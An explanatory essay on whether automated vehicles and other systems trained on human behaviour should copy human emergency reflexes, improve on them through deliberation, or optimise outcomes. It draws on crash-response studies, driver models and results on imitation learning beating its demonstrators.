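# Emergency reactions in systems trained on human behaviour: copying human reflexes or improving on them

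## What counts as an emergency reflex, and three ways to train a response

Many automated vehicles, robots and software agents learn how to act from recordings of people. People act differently when they have no time to think, and a machine that learns from them may pick up that behaviour, such as reacting late, braking hard out of habit, or wrongly guessing what another driver will do next. Engineers and regulators have to decide how much of this behaviour a machine should keep, and the decision is partly an ethical one.

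Two cars approach each other on a two-lane road, each at 50 km/h. When they are 56 metres apart, one drifts over the centre line. If neither driver reacts, the cars will collide in two seconds. The other driver can brake, steer towards the shoulder, steer towards the lane that the drifting car is leaving, or brake and steer together. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) lists figures from a 1977 experiment at 60 km/h, in which drivers needed 0.4 to 0.5 seconds to respond by sight, another 0.3 to 0.4 seconds before they steered, and 0.1 seconds more to start the manoeuvre. In that total of 0.8 to 1.0 seconds, the two cars would close 22 to 28 metres, up to half the gap, before the driver's response began.

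### The question in three versions

An automated car that learned from people could respond in three ways in that driver's place. It could do what a person would do, which may well be to brake hard in a straight line. It could do what the same person would do after a minute to study the same view of the road, when they might notice that the other car is crossing at a steep angle and that the lane behind it is about to be free. Or it could do whatever gives the best outcome, even if no person would choose it or could carry it out, such as starting to swerve a tenth of a second after the drift begins.

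Two of these standards need to be more precise before anyone can use them. "With time to think" has to mean more time but no more knowledge. Otherwise it becomes hindsight, which makes drivers look slower than they were. For "best outcome", someone has to decide what counts (injuries to the people in the car, injuries to everyone, damage to property). It also has to mean the best outcome that can be expected given what the sensors show at that moment, because the oncoming car may still swerve back.

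All three standards would lead to the same action if people already did the best thing in a hurry. The choice between them matters to the extent that hurried actions are worse than considered ones, and considered ones are worse than the best available.

### What an emergency reflex is

An emergency reflex is the action a person takes in an urgent conflict with too little time to deliberate. *Justification Based Reasoning in Dynamic Conflict Resolution* (2019) repeats the standard definition from traffic research, in which a conflict occurs when two or more road users are approaching each other so closely that a collision is imminent unless somebody's movement changes.

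"Reflex" is a loose term here, because an emergency reflex is defined by the situation and the shortage of time, regardless of what happens in the nerves. A bodily reflex, such as a blink or the startle at a loud bang, needs no learning and is very hard to suppress. A practised skill, such as keeping a car in its lane, is quick because of long repetition, and drivers use it all day when nothing is wrong. An emergency reflex can include both. The driver facing the oncoming car may stiffen from startle and also stamp on the brake, which is a learned action. Stamping on the brake is only a skill when the driver does it on a practice track at an expected signal.

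A considered decision differs from an emergency reflex because the person compares options first, as when a driver decides before setting out not to overtake on a certain road at night. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver using active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience that living things act to keep surprise low. The simulated driver sticks to its current plan while evidence builds up that the plan no longer fits the situation. Once that evidence passes a threshold, the driver generates a few new plans and takes the best one. The set is small because people can weigh only so much under time pressure. On this account, an emergency reflex also involves choosing between options, though only a few, so it is less distinct from a considered decision than it first seems.

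It can also be hard to tell when to start timing a response. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that real traffic often offers no clear-cut event to time from, and describes a method that starts timing when the first surprising evidence of a conflict appears. For the drifting car, that could be the first few centimetres of drift, the moment a tyre touches the line, or the moment when no innocent explanation is left. The same braking response has a longer measured time under the first choice than under the last, so a claim that a machine reacts faster than a person depends partly on when the researcher started timing.

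### Time to collision, and two kinds of avoidance

The usual measure of urgency is time to collision, the time left before two road users hit each other if both carry on as they are. For one car following another, *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) gives it as a simple ratio:

time to collision = gap between the cars ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

In a head-on approach the two speeds add, so the case above gives 56 metres divided by 27.8 metres per second, or about two seconds. The ratio assumes that both speeds are constant, and Euro NCAP, the European car-safety testing programme, makes the same assumption in its own definition.

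That assumption makes time to collision easy to compute but sometimes badly wrong. Suppose one car follows five metres behind another, both at 100 km/h. The gap is not closing, so the time to collision is infinite. Then the car in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared. After 0.3 seconds the formula gives 1.9 seconds, but if the driver behind does nothing, the cars will touch in 0.8 seconds. A high time to collision is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a low one is still a good sign of danger.

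UN Regulation 157 on automated lane-keeping systems (reproduced on the legal site Lexploria) nevertheless includes a time to collision among its conditions for cases in which another car cuts in. Another condition is that the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

Drivers can prevent a collision at two stages. Conflict avoidance means not getting into a dangerous situation. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2023) simulates a driver who is about to pass an object that might hide a pedestrian. A driver who believes somebody may step out slows down early enough to stop without braking harshly. Collision avoidance means escaping the danger once it exists. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, use the term for urgent evasive manoeuvres after another road user does something surprising. They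 call the party who has to react the responder.

Emergency reflexes are one part of collision avoidance, which complicates any comparison between people and machines. A system that slows down before every blind spot may crash less often than people without having better reflexes.

### Noise, bias and limit

One reason hurried actions go wrong is noise, which is error that varies at random between people or occasions. When drivers swerve, some turn the wheel slightly too far and others not quite far enough, and over a large group these errors tend to cancel out.

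Bias is error that most people make in the same direction. Drivers generally expect others to obey the rules of the road, and Schumann and colleagues build this expectation into their simulated driver, which at first leans towards predicting that an oncoming car will return to its own lane. When the car keeps coming, this expectation delays the simulated driver's response. Although it is an error in the two-second case, the expectation is sound in ordinary traffic. Without it, the simulated driver would expect any car in the next lane to come across, and would take evasive action against cars that were staying in their lane.

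A limit is error that the human body or brain forces on a person. For example, people work the accelerator and the brake with one foot, and the model includes 0.2 seconds for moving it between the pedals. Its simulated driver also judges approach by how fast the other vehicle's image grows, and cannot detect the approach when that growth is below a certain rate.

One late response can contain all of these. Suppose a recording shows that a driver braked 1.3 seconds after the other car began to drift. Some of that delay was the time the driver's eyes, nerves and foot took to respond. Some may have been spent waiting for the other car to return, and some was particular to that driver on that day. The recording gives only the total delay, so a car that learns from it has the foot's travel time in its data even though it has no foot to move.

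### Three ways to train a response

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose an action in each situation. The usual notation is π(a|s), the probability of choosing action *a* in situation *s*. In the two-second case, *s* would include the positions and speeds of both cars, and *a* would be some amount of braking and steering.

Imitation learning trains a policy to do what recorded people did. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats the recording as a long list of pairs, each a situation and the action the person took in it, and predicts the action from the situation. As Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out, training adjusts the network to

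maximise Σ log π(a|s), summed over the recorded pairs (s, a).

The sum grows as the policy gives more probability to the actions people actually took. The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, which is easier to compute and leaves the best policy unchanged. (Where actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, a common substitute is to minimise the squared difference between the predicted action and the recorded one.)

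Suppose ten drivers meet the same oncoming car; seven brake and three swerve. If *p* is the probability that the policy brakes, the objective is 7 log *p* + 3 log(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.7, so the trained policy brakes seven times in ten. Which drivers crashed does not affect the calculation. Behaviour cloning assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally, but Santana acknowledges that human demonstrators often hesitate, overshoot turns and respond imprecisely when things change fast.

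Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total of a score, called the reward, over time. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less. In the ordinary version, the system tries actions in a simulator or in the world and sees what follows. Offline reinforcement learning has to find a high-scoring policy from recorded behaviour alone. It can favour the recorded actions that turned out well, but it has no direct evidence about actions that nobody took. The people in the recording need not be experts. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compares training methods and lists "expert demos" as the input to behaviour cloning, but only "behavioral data" as the input to offline reinforcement learning.

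An explicit objective is a reward, cost or rule, written by designers, that defines a good outcome regardless of what people did. Lu and colleagues use a simple one for collisions. The reward is zero while the car is at least one metre from the nearest vehicle, and below that it drops by the same amount as the gap, so a gap of 0.4 metres scores −0.6. A separate term penalises leaving the road. A system can pursue such an objective by trial and error in simulation, by searching through possible manoeuvres in real time, or by following a fixed rule such as "brake fully when the time to collision drops below a set value".

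Offline reinforcement learning also needs a score, and designers often write it, so the methods overlap. They differ most clearly in what they take from people:

| Method | What it takes from people |
|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Their actions, as the standard to match |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Their actions and what followed, as evidence of what works |
| Explicit objective | The designers' view of a good outcome, and often recorded traffic to practise in |

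When Lu and colleagues train a policy in simulation (last row), the other cars and the pedestrians replay movements from real recordings, so the policy is exposed to human behaviour even where the reward does not depend on that behaviour.

Imitation fits the first version of the question, and an explicit objective fits the third. Offline reinforcement learning falls somewhere between them, since it optimises for a good outcome but learns only from what people tried. None of the three naturally matches what a person would do with time to think. A variant of imitation learning called DAgger comes closer. The system acts first, and an expert then labels each situation it got into with the action it should have taken. Santana presents this as a fix for a different problem, the tendency of a cloned policy to drift into situations missing from its data. But an expert who labels a near-crash afterwards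 is no longer in a hurry, so the labels can be deliberate decisions where the original recording would have contained an emergency reflex.

Recordings alone are not enough to compare these policies with a person, because a recording of a driver who swerved cannot show what the other car would have done if the driver had braked. A closed-loop test deals with this by letting the system's actions change what happens next, usually in a simulator. Testers may then place a reference driver, a computer model of a competent human driver, in the same simulated conflict. Kusano and colleagues model a driver who is unimpaired and has both eyes on the conflict. UN Regulation 157 uses a similar standard, the "competent and careful human driver", for situations that its specific rules do not cover.

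### Why the question is practical

An automated system's emergency behaviour mattered less when a person sat ready to take over, but some systems now drive without one. A Level 4 driving system, on the industry's automation scale, handles the whole driving task within its operating area and, as Kusano and colleagues stress, does not rely on immediate human intervention. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven over 270 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, by its own count. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Tesla's Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas in December 2026. The Cybercab has no pedals or steering wheel, so a passenger who sees the oncoming car cannot take over the driving.

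These systems tend to start from human data, even when they later learn from other sources. Waymo says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it used to rely heavily on manual driving to train its system. Its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage, and the company also trains the system by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with rewards and penalties for its actions.

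Robots often start learning in a similar way. A person steers the robot with a joystick or keyboard while a computer records each situation with the command given, and these pairs become training data. The robot then learns to copy whatever the operator did when something slipped.

Software agents are programs, mostly built on language models, that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. These models first learn from text that people wrote, including plenty of advice on crashed servers and lost data. Many agents now work for long stretches with nobody approving each step. An agent that finds a database filling up at night may have ten minutes to choose between waiting, adding storage and deleting something. That is more than enough time to compute an answer, so if the agent acts hastily, the cause is probably its training or its instructions.

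## What people do in the last seconds before a crash

In recordings of real traffic, surprised drivers mostly brake, although many people believe they swerve by instinct. A policy trained on recorded drivers learns what those drivers did, even when that differs from what people think drivers do.

### Braking with a free lane alongside

The second Strategic Highway Research Program, a US project, used video, radar and motion sensors to make naturalistic (unstaged) recordings of over 3,000 people driving nearly 40 million miles. In *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes*, Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues (2021) studied 286 events from these recordings in which the recorded driver hit or nearly hit the vehicle ahead. In 255 of them, the driver braked and stayed in their lane. In the other 31, the driver braked first and then steered into another lane.

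Reviewers watched the video of each event and judged that most of the drivers, 180 in all, had a feasible escape path. A total of 31 drivers steered, so at least 149 of those 180 braked in their lane instead.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which drivers would steer. Drivers tended to steer when they had a free lane and had been watching the road for about a second or more before the danger grew. Those who noticed the danger with 4.1 seconds or less to collision tended only to brake, even with a free lane. If swerving were an instinct, most of the swerves should have come from the drivers with the least time. Some drivers did steer very late, but video showed that they had braked first and then realised the next lane was safe.

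The exact thresholds deserve little weight. To balance the data, the researchers copied 29 steering events until they had 232. The reported accuracy of 95.86% matches 139 correct answers out of 145, and 145 is 30% of the enlarged data set. The researchers therefore probably split the data after copying, which would put copies of the same event in both the training and the test data.

We can't conclude from these counts that braking was a mistake. Of the 286 events, 8 were crashes and 278 were near-crashes, so braking worked for most of these drivers. Nobody replayed the events with swerving instead of braking, and a driver who swerves can hit a car in the next lane. The reviewers who judged that lane clear could also rewatch the video, whereas the drivers had to decide in the moment.

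### How often drivers do nothing

Sarkar and colleagues cite Kaplan and Prato's analysis of a US crash database, in which 68% of crashes involved no avoidance response. In naturalistic recordings, by contrast, most crashes include braking, steering or both.

Much of the gap arises because the databases rely on reconstructions made after each crash from witnesses and physical traces such as skid marks. If a driver braked without leaving a mark and nobody saw it, the crash looks the same in the record as one where the driver did nothing. In one of the database analyses that Sarkar and colleagues review, the driver's response was "unknown" in over 60% of cases.

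Naturalistic samples have the opposite bias. A near-crash usually avoids becoming a crash because somebody reacted, so a sample made up mostly of near-crashes will contain few drivers who did nothing. Experiments avoid both problems, and some people in them still fail to respond. Schumann and colleagues report on a Canadian simulator study in which a car turned into the driver's path without stopping. About 10% of the 26 drivers, or two or three people, collided without any noticeable reaction, possibly because they were distracted. The sample is small, but it suggests that the true figure is above zero and well below 68%.

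### Steering too much and braking too little

A more specific version of the belief in swerving is that frightened drivers turn the wheel too far. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, took this seriously in the 1990s because of a puzzle about antilock brakes. Cars with antilock brakes had 24% fewer fatal crashes with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road.

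Excessive steering could explain both figures. When ordinary brakes lock the front wheels, the car slides straight on however far the driver turns the steering wheel. Antilock brakes keep the wheels rolling, so the car goes where the driver steers. If drivers panic and steer too sharply, antilock brakes would help them miss the other car but would also let them steer off the road.

Mazzae, Barickman and colleagues (2003), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 5.2/5.3*, tested drivers' emergency reactions on a track. They told the drivers the study was about ordinary driving and led them through the same intersection several times. On the last pass, a foam car carrying a life-size photograph of a real one moved 1.8 metres into their lane when they were 2.5 or 3 seconds away. On dry pavement, 94% of 192 drivers both braked and steered, as did 98% of 53 drivers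 on wet pavement. About half steered before they braked.

The set-up accounts for part of these figures, which makes them weaker evidence for a swerving instinct. The researchers chose this conflict because it was likely to make people steer, and the foam car left part of the lane open. They also counted any turn of the wheel above 6 degrees as steering, and the first turn averaged only about 30 degrees. Over 90% of the drivers lifted their foot off the accelerator before doing anything else. McGehee, Mazzae and colleagues (2000), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake Systems Research Program Task 5, Part 1*, staged a similar conflict for 120 people in a driving simulator. All of them braked and steered, but 79% braked first and 17% steered first. Together with the rear-end recordings, this suggests that people brake by default and add steering when they can see a gap.

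Some drivers on the track did steer violently. On dry pavement, drivers turned the steering wheel to a peak of 53 degrees on average to get round the foam car, and the largest turn was 271 degrees. Yet only four drivers on dry pavement and one on wet put a wheel off the road. On dry pavement, drivers with ordinary brakes who locked their wheels turned the steering wheel significantly further than those who did not, probably because the car was not responding. Mazzae and colleagues concluded that excessive steering happens but may not explain the run-off-road crashes. They tested only at about 45 mph on dry pavement and 35 mph on wet, and recommended tests at higher speeds.

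Overcorrection, which is steering too far on the way back after a swerve, has better support than a violent first swerve, though much of the evidence is old. McGehee and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment by Koppa and Hayes in which drivers dodged obstacles and changed lanes suddenly. Drivers who lost control always did so in the recovery phase. The track study's averages don't by themselves show overcorrection. On dry pavement, the first recovery movement averaged 100 degrees, against 56 degrees for the movement that avoided the car, but these figures measure the whole sweep of the wheel. A driver who has turned 53 degrees to the left must turn 53 degrees back to straighten the wheel, and then about as far again to the right to line the car up with the road, so a well-judged return would need a sweep of roughly 100 degrees.

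The track study offers stronger evidence of drivers braking too little. Drivers on dry pavement took an average of 2.3 seconds to reach their hardest braking, which used up most of the 2.5 or 3 seconds. Only 31% of them braked hard enough to lock the wheels or set off the antilock system. Mazzae and colleagues also describe a 1995 study by Prynne and Martin, who sent painted figures of children into the path of 77 drivers. Of these, 66 pressed the brake moderately, paused, and pressed harder only when that didn't seem to be enough. In the track study, 27% of drivers on dry pavement missed the brake pedal once.

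### From the first sign to the brake

A response that takes over a second includes several delays, and the simulated driver built by Schumann and colleagues accounts for each. In one example from the 2026 version, published in *Nature Communications*, the simulated driver is travelling at 15 metres per second, 1.5 seconds behind another car. It begins to slow down 1.4 seconds after the car in front brakes hard.

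The first 0.6 seconds go on seeing the problem. The cue is the growth of the other car's image on the retina, which psychologists call looming. A car of width *w* at distance *d* fills an angle of roughly *w*/*d*, so if the gap closes at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of about

looming = *w* × *v* ÷ *d*²

At twice the distance, the same closing speed produces a quarter as much looming. When the car in front starts to brake, the closing speed is zero, and it has to build up before the looming passes the simulated driver's detection threshold.

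The next 0.6 seconds go on accumulating surprise. At each moment the simulated driver works out how badly its current plan, to carry on at the same speed, fits what it wants, and adds the result to a running total. In a follow-up paper that adds emotion to the model, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, write the rule as

*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ + *λε*ₜ

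*E* is the total, *ε* is how far the current plan falls short of the best possible outcome, and *λ* sets how much each shortfall counts. When a conflict worsens quickly, *E* reaches the replanning threshold sooner, which fits a consistent finding that people respond faster in more urgent conflicts.

At the threshold, the simulated driver scores a few new plans on keeping up speed, staying in lane, avoiding harsh braking or steering, avoiding a collision or at least softening it, and leaving a safety margin. In this example it brakes hard, because leaving the lane would lower the score more than losing speed. Planning takes no extra time in the model, but moving the foot from one pedal to the other takes the last 0.2 seconds. On NHTSA's dry track, real drivers took about 0.3 seconds from releasing the accelerator until the brake light came on.

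Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to match human data, and a model can produce the right total from the wrong parts. Two results still support it. It matched the median reaction times in the Canadian intersection study to within about 0.2 seconds without being adjusted to that study. And when they removed one mechanism at a time, the fit got worse in ways that made sense. Without the looming threshold, for example, the simulated driver braked too early when the car in front was far away.

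### An oncoming car with no clear way out

The most useful human data on whether systems should copy human reflexes come from a simulator experiment by Johnson and colleagues at the University of Leeds, which Schumann and colleagues used to test their model. An oncoming car suddenly steered towards the participant's lane in one of three ways, and 21 or 22 drivers faced each version. In the steep version, the car crossed at a sharp angle, and most drivers escaped by steering towards the lane it had left. In the shallow version, the car came only partly into their lane, and most escaped by steering towards the shoulder. In the medium version, the car headed straight for them, and most collided with it.

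The oncoming car began to steer at the same time to collision in all three versions, so lack of time cannot explain the difference. Johnson and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty. In the medium version, drivers could not tell whether the car would continue across or turn back, and neither side was clearly safe to steer towards.

The simulated driver failed in the same scenario, colliding in 82.3% of medium incursions but only 6.3% of shallow ones. When Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many plans at each decision, its collision rate fell to 51.6% in medium incursions and 3.1% in shallow ones.

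This experiment comes close to comparing a hurried driver with the same driver given time to think. The simulated driver has the same eyes, foot and expectations, and still waits for surprise to build up, but it can compare many more options. In the medium version, this change alone prevents more than a third of the collisions. More than half the runs still end in a crash, so much of the failure has other causes. The result also comes from a model that its makers had tuned partly on these same incursions, and nobody has shown that people given more time would improve as much.

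Drivers' expectations explain some of the rest. When Schumann and colleagues removed the simulated driver's assumption that others obey the rules, the simulated driver avoided nearly every collision at the Canadian intersection. It also had fewer collisions in the medium incursion, but more in the shallow one.

Faster reactions did not always help either. Another version of the simulated driver made a new plan at every step instead of waiting for surprise to build up. It avoided every collision with the car that turned without stopping, but it usually crashed in the shallow incursion. There it braked at once, before it was clear which side would be safe, and stopped in the oncoming car's path. By the time it could have picked a side, it could no longer move sideways because it was standing still.

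### Judging the choice without hindsight

One version of the simulated driver avoided every collision with the oncoming car. Schumann and colleagues had removed its uncertainty about the other car's movements, so it predicted a single path, treated that path as certain and swerved early into the opposite lane. This version looks like the best driver on the recorded outcomes, which come from tests where the oncoming car was programmed never to turn back. If the oncoming car had turned back, the early swerve could have caused a head-on crash.

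Suppose that when the driver has to decide, there is a 60% chance that the oncoming car will keep crossing into the driver's lane and a 40% chance that it will return to its own. Swerving into the oncoming car's lane then fails four times in ten. Someone who studies only the cases in which the car kept crossing will see the swerve succeed every time and conclude that drivers who hesitated were slow or confused. To judge those drivers fairly, we have to count both possibilities, using the chances as they looked to the driver.

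By that standard, several of the delays and failures above are not clearly errors. The table sorts them into noise, bias, limits and reasonable responses to uncertainty.

| What drivers do | Best classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to move the foot to the brake | Limit | People work both pedals with one foot |
| Fail to notice a distant car closing slowly | Limit | Its image grows too slowly to see |
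| Consider only a few plans | Limit | Time and mental capacity are short |
| Miss the pedal, or misjudge the size of a turn | Noise | The error varies from driver to driver |
| Press the brake moderately, then pause | Probably bias | Most drivers do it, though it is cheap if the alarm is false |
| Steer hard with the front wheels locked | Bias | It rests on a false belief that the car will still turn |
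| Expect the other driver to obey the rules | Reasonable, but a bias once the rule is broken | It is usually right, and costs time when it is wrong |
| Wait before choosing a side | Reasonable response to uncertainty | An early choice can be the wrong one |
| Brake with a free lane alongside | Unsettled | Nobody has shown that steering would have gone better |

The table omits overcorrection because the evidence does not show how common it is, or whether drivers who lose control while recovering all make the same mistake.

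### Overconfidence acts earlier

Most drivers think they drive better than most other drivers. If this affects crashes, it probably does so mainly before the last seconds, when a driver chooses a speed and a following distance. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed, the one in front brakes, and the one behind later brakes just as hard. The car behind loses ground only during its driver's response time, so it stops safely if

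following gap in seconds ≥ response time in seconds

A driver who takes one second to respond has a second to spare when following two seconds behind another car, but at half a second behind cannot prevent a collision by braking, however skilled they are. In simulated rear-end conflicts by Schumann and colleagues, the model responded in about a second when gaps were short and collided only at the shortest gap, half a second.

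The best-known evidence of overconfidence is a survey by Ola Svenson (1981), *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* Svenson asked students in the United States and Sweden to compare their driving with the other participants'. Among the Americans, 93% put themselves in the more skilful half and 88% in the safer half. The Swedish figures were 69% and 77%. Koppel and colleagues (2023) repeated the survey and found the same pattern.

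When 93% of a group place themselves in its better half, some of them must be wrong, but they may still have reasoned well. *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) showed that sensible people can produce such results. Suppose half of all drivers are good, with a 10% chance of a crash in their first ten years, and the other half are poor, with a 40% chance. After ten years, 75% of drivers have not crashed, and 60% of those are good drivers (45 out of every 75). Each driver without a crash is therefore right to think "I am probably in the better half", and three quarters of all drivers will think so. People also mean different things by skill, so a cautious driver and a quick one can each be the better driver by their own definition.

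Svenson's survey measured opinions, so it cannot show that confident drivers take more risks. A Munich taxi study described by McGehee and colleagues comes closer. Researchers randomly assigned drivers to taxis with or without antilock brakes and told them which they had. Passengers secretly rated the driving without knowing which brakes the taxi had, and the drivers with antilock brakes drove significantly less cautiously. Confidence in the car is not quite the same as confidence in oneself, but it did change how people drove before any emergency. The effect may not be general. Mazzae and colleagues report that when NHTSA observed traffic on public roads, cars with antilock brakes went slightly faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

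Drivers also choose when to look away. In 126 of the 286 rear-end events that Sarkar and colleagues studied, the driver's eyes were off the road when the time to collision fell to ten seconds, and in 190 the driver was doing something else while driving. Some of these drivers may have been too sure that nothing would happen or that they would react in time. Others may have been bored or used to checking a phone. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from video of where the drivers looked.

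## Which human errors a copy keeps and which it removes

A policy trained by behaviour cloning estimates how often people took each action in a given situation. It must then turn those proportions into one action. It can sample, choosing at random in the same proportions as people did. It can vote, always taking the most common action. Or it can average, taking the mean of everyone's actions, such as the mean steering angle. This choice affects which human errors survive, and a rule that removes one kind of error can make another kind worse.

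### Sampling cannot beat the best driver

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a system that only copies people can outperform all of them, which they call transcendence. In their set-up, several experts produce the training data, and a random one of them supplies the action in each situation. A perfect copy of this data gives each action the average of the experts' probabilities:

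copy(a|s) = [π₁(a|s) + π₂(a|s) + … + πₖ(a|s)] ÷ k

Here *k* is the number of experts and π₁ to πₖ are their policies. Expected reward is the sum of each action's reward times its probability, so averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their expected rewards. An average is never higher than its highest member, so a copy that samples can't beat the best expert.

Suppose three drivers avoid a collision in 50%, 60% and 70% of the same conflicts. A perfect copy of all three will avoid a collision in 60% of those conflicts. More recordings of these drivers won't change that.

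### Voting removes scattered errors

Suppose that in a hypothetical conflict, every driver chooses the best action 60% of the time and makes each of four different mistakes 10% of the time. A copy that samples from the drivers' actions is also right 60% of the time. A copy that always picks the most common action is right every time. It does better than every driver it learned from, even though its training included no information about which actions worked.

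The result depends partly on how the mistakes are distributed among drivers. If 60% of drivers always choose the best action and the other 40% never do, voting still selects that action, but it performs no better than the good drivers.

There is also a middle ground between sampling and voting. Designers usually control it with a setting called temperature, written τ, which raises each probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

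new p(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) ÷ Σ p(b)^(1/τ), summed over all actions b

At a temperature τ of 1, the policy samples actions from the distribution it learned. As τ approaches zero, it increasingly picks the most likely action, which amounts to taking a vote among the experts. At τ = 0.5, the 60% in the example becomes 90%. Zhang and colleagues prove that a policy with a low enough temperature outperforms the best expert if and only if voting does.

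Voting provably works in two simple cases. In one, a single expert usually knows the best action but sometimes picks at random. The random picks spread across all the options, so voting discards them and the copy beats its teacher. In the other, each expert is perfect in one area and guesses everywhere else. With five experts, five equally common areas and ten possible actions, the combined data give the best action a probability of 0.28 and every other action 0.08. Voting therefore always finds the best action, while each expert alone finds it 28% of the time.

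As that case shows, a copy can choose the best action even when most of the people it copies don't. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on text from simulated experts. Each expert knew only 20% of a set of invented facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature.

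### The chess test

Zhang and colleagues then tested the theory on people, using games from Lichess, an online chess site. Players' ratings rise when they win and fall when they lose; the average was about 1500 in 2020. The researchers trained three models to predict the next move from written records of games, one using players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the last up to 1500. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels.

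With the temperature close to zero, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not improve on the best players in its training data.

Much of the gain came from a small share of positions. For the model capped at 1000, voting raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious mistake decides the game. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, so the effect isn't limited to chess.

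Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve because stronger players' errors are less scattered. In their terms, a player rated 1000 behaves like a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not behave like a noisy player rated 2000. In positions that came up more than 100 times, the players' moves did become less varied as the rating cap rose.

These are only three data sets, and another explanation also fits them. All three models were the same size and played without being given the board position, so they may have been unable to play much above a rating of 1500. In that case, we could learn little about human error from the third result.

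### Voting makes shared errors universal

When most people make the same mistake, voting makes things worse. Suppose, hypothetically, that 89% of drivers brake in their lane in a conflict where steering would be better. A copy that samples will steer 11% of the time. A copy that votes will never steer, so an 89% habit has become a 100% one. (In the rear-end recordings described earlier, 89% of drivers did brake without steering, but nobody has shown that steering would have been better for them.)

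*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured shared errors in 15 language models rather than in people. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

People's errors cluster too. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a neural network could tell, from the board alone, if more than 10% of the players who had faced a chess position had blundered, meaning they made a move that seriously reduced their chance of winning. The network was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which suggests that some positions lead many people to make mistakes. But a blunder rate just above 10% still leaves most players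 avoiding the blunder, so a vote among them would probably give a sound move in many of these positions.

The same paper introduced Maia, a chess program that plays the move a human player would be most likely to make. Choosing moves this way amounts to taking a vote among human players, so any human bias in Maia's play is one that voting did not remove. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) compared Maia with Leela, a program that learned by playing against itself, to check for several biases that earlier writers had documented in human players, such as preferring the centre of the board to the sides and following rules of thumb from chess clubs. Most of the biases showed up in Maia's moves. One exception was the human reluctance to move pieces backwards, which was no stronger in Maia than in Leela.

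The rolling stop, in which a driver slows at a stop sign without halting, is the best candidate for an inherited driving habit. The evidence comes mainly from Tesla's own statements. In August 2023 (InsideEVs, *Tesla Full Self-Driving Version 12.3*), Elon Musk livestreamed a drive with a new version of the company's driving software, in which neural networks replaced most of the hand-written code. InsideEVs reported that Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, citing the company's data, said only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted. Even so, the car slowed and rolled over the line at one intersection.

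If the 0.5% figure is right, a copy that samples from human behaviour would stop completely at about one sign in 200, and a copy that always picks the most common behaviour would never stop completely. But Tesla is the only source for the figure, and a single rolled stop could have another cause. Other developers filter this part of the human data. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes training a driving model for stop signs, using the recorded driver as the example where that driver stopped completely at a real sign. It also describes a rule-based expert that aims to stop half a metre before the line.

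### Who supplies the examples

Zhang and colleagues assume that every expert is equally likely to supply the data in any situation. Real experts are not spread so evenly, and Abreu and colleagues show that this can help. Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so text about law leans towards people who know it. The copy can then be right even where most people share a misconception. For two experts, *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that a copy can beat both only if

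the average of (reward of *a* − reward of *b*) × (share of *a* − share of *b*) is above zero

where "share" is the proportion of the examples of a situation that each expert supplies. In plain words, whoever handles a situation better has to supply more of the examples of it.

Emergencies may not meet this condition. A driver who follows half a second behind the car in front has more close calls than one who leaves two seconds, and so supplies more of the recorded emergencies. If close followers also respond worse, a copy will learn its emergency behaviour mostly from the drivers who respond worse. They may not respond worse, though, since they get more practice.

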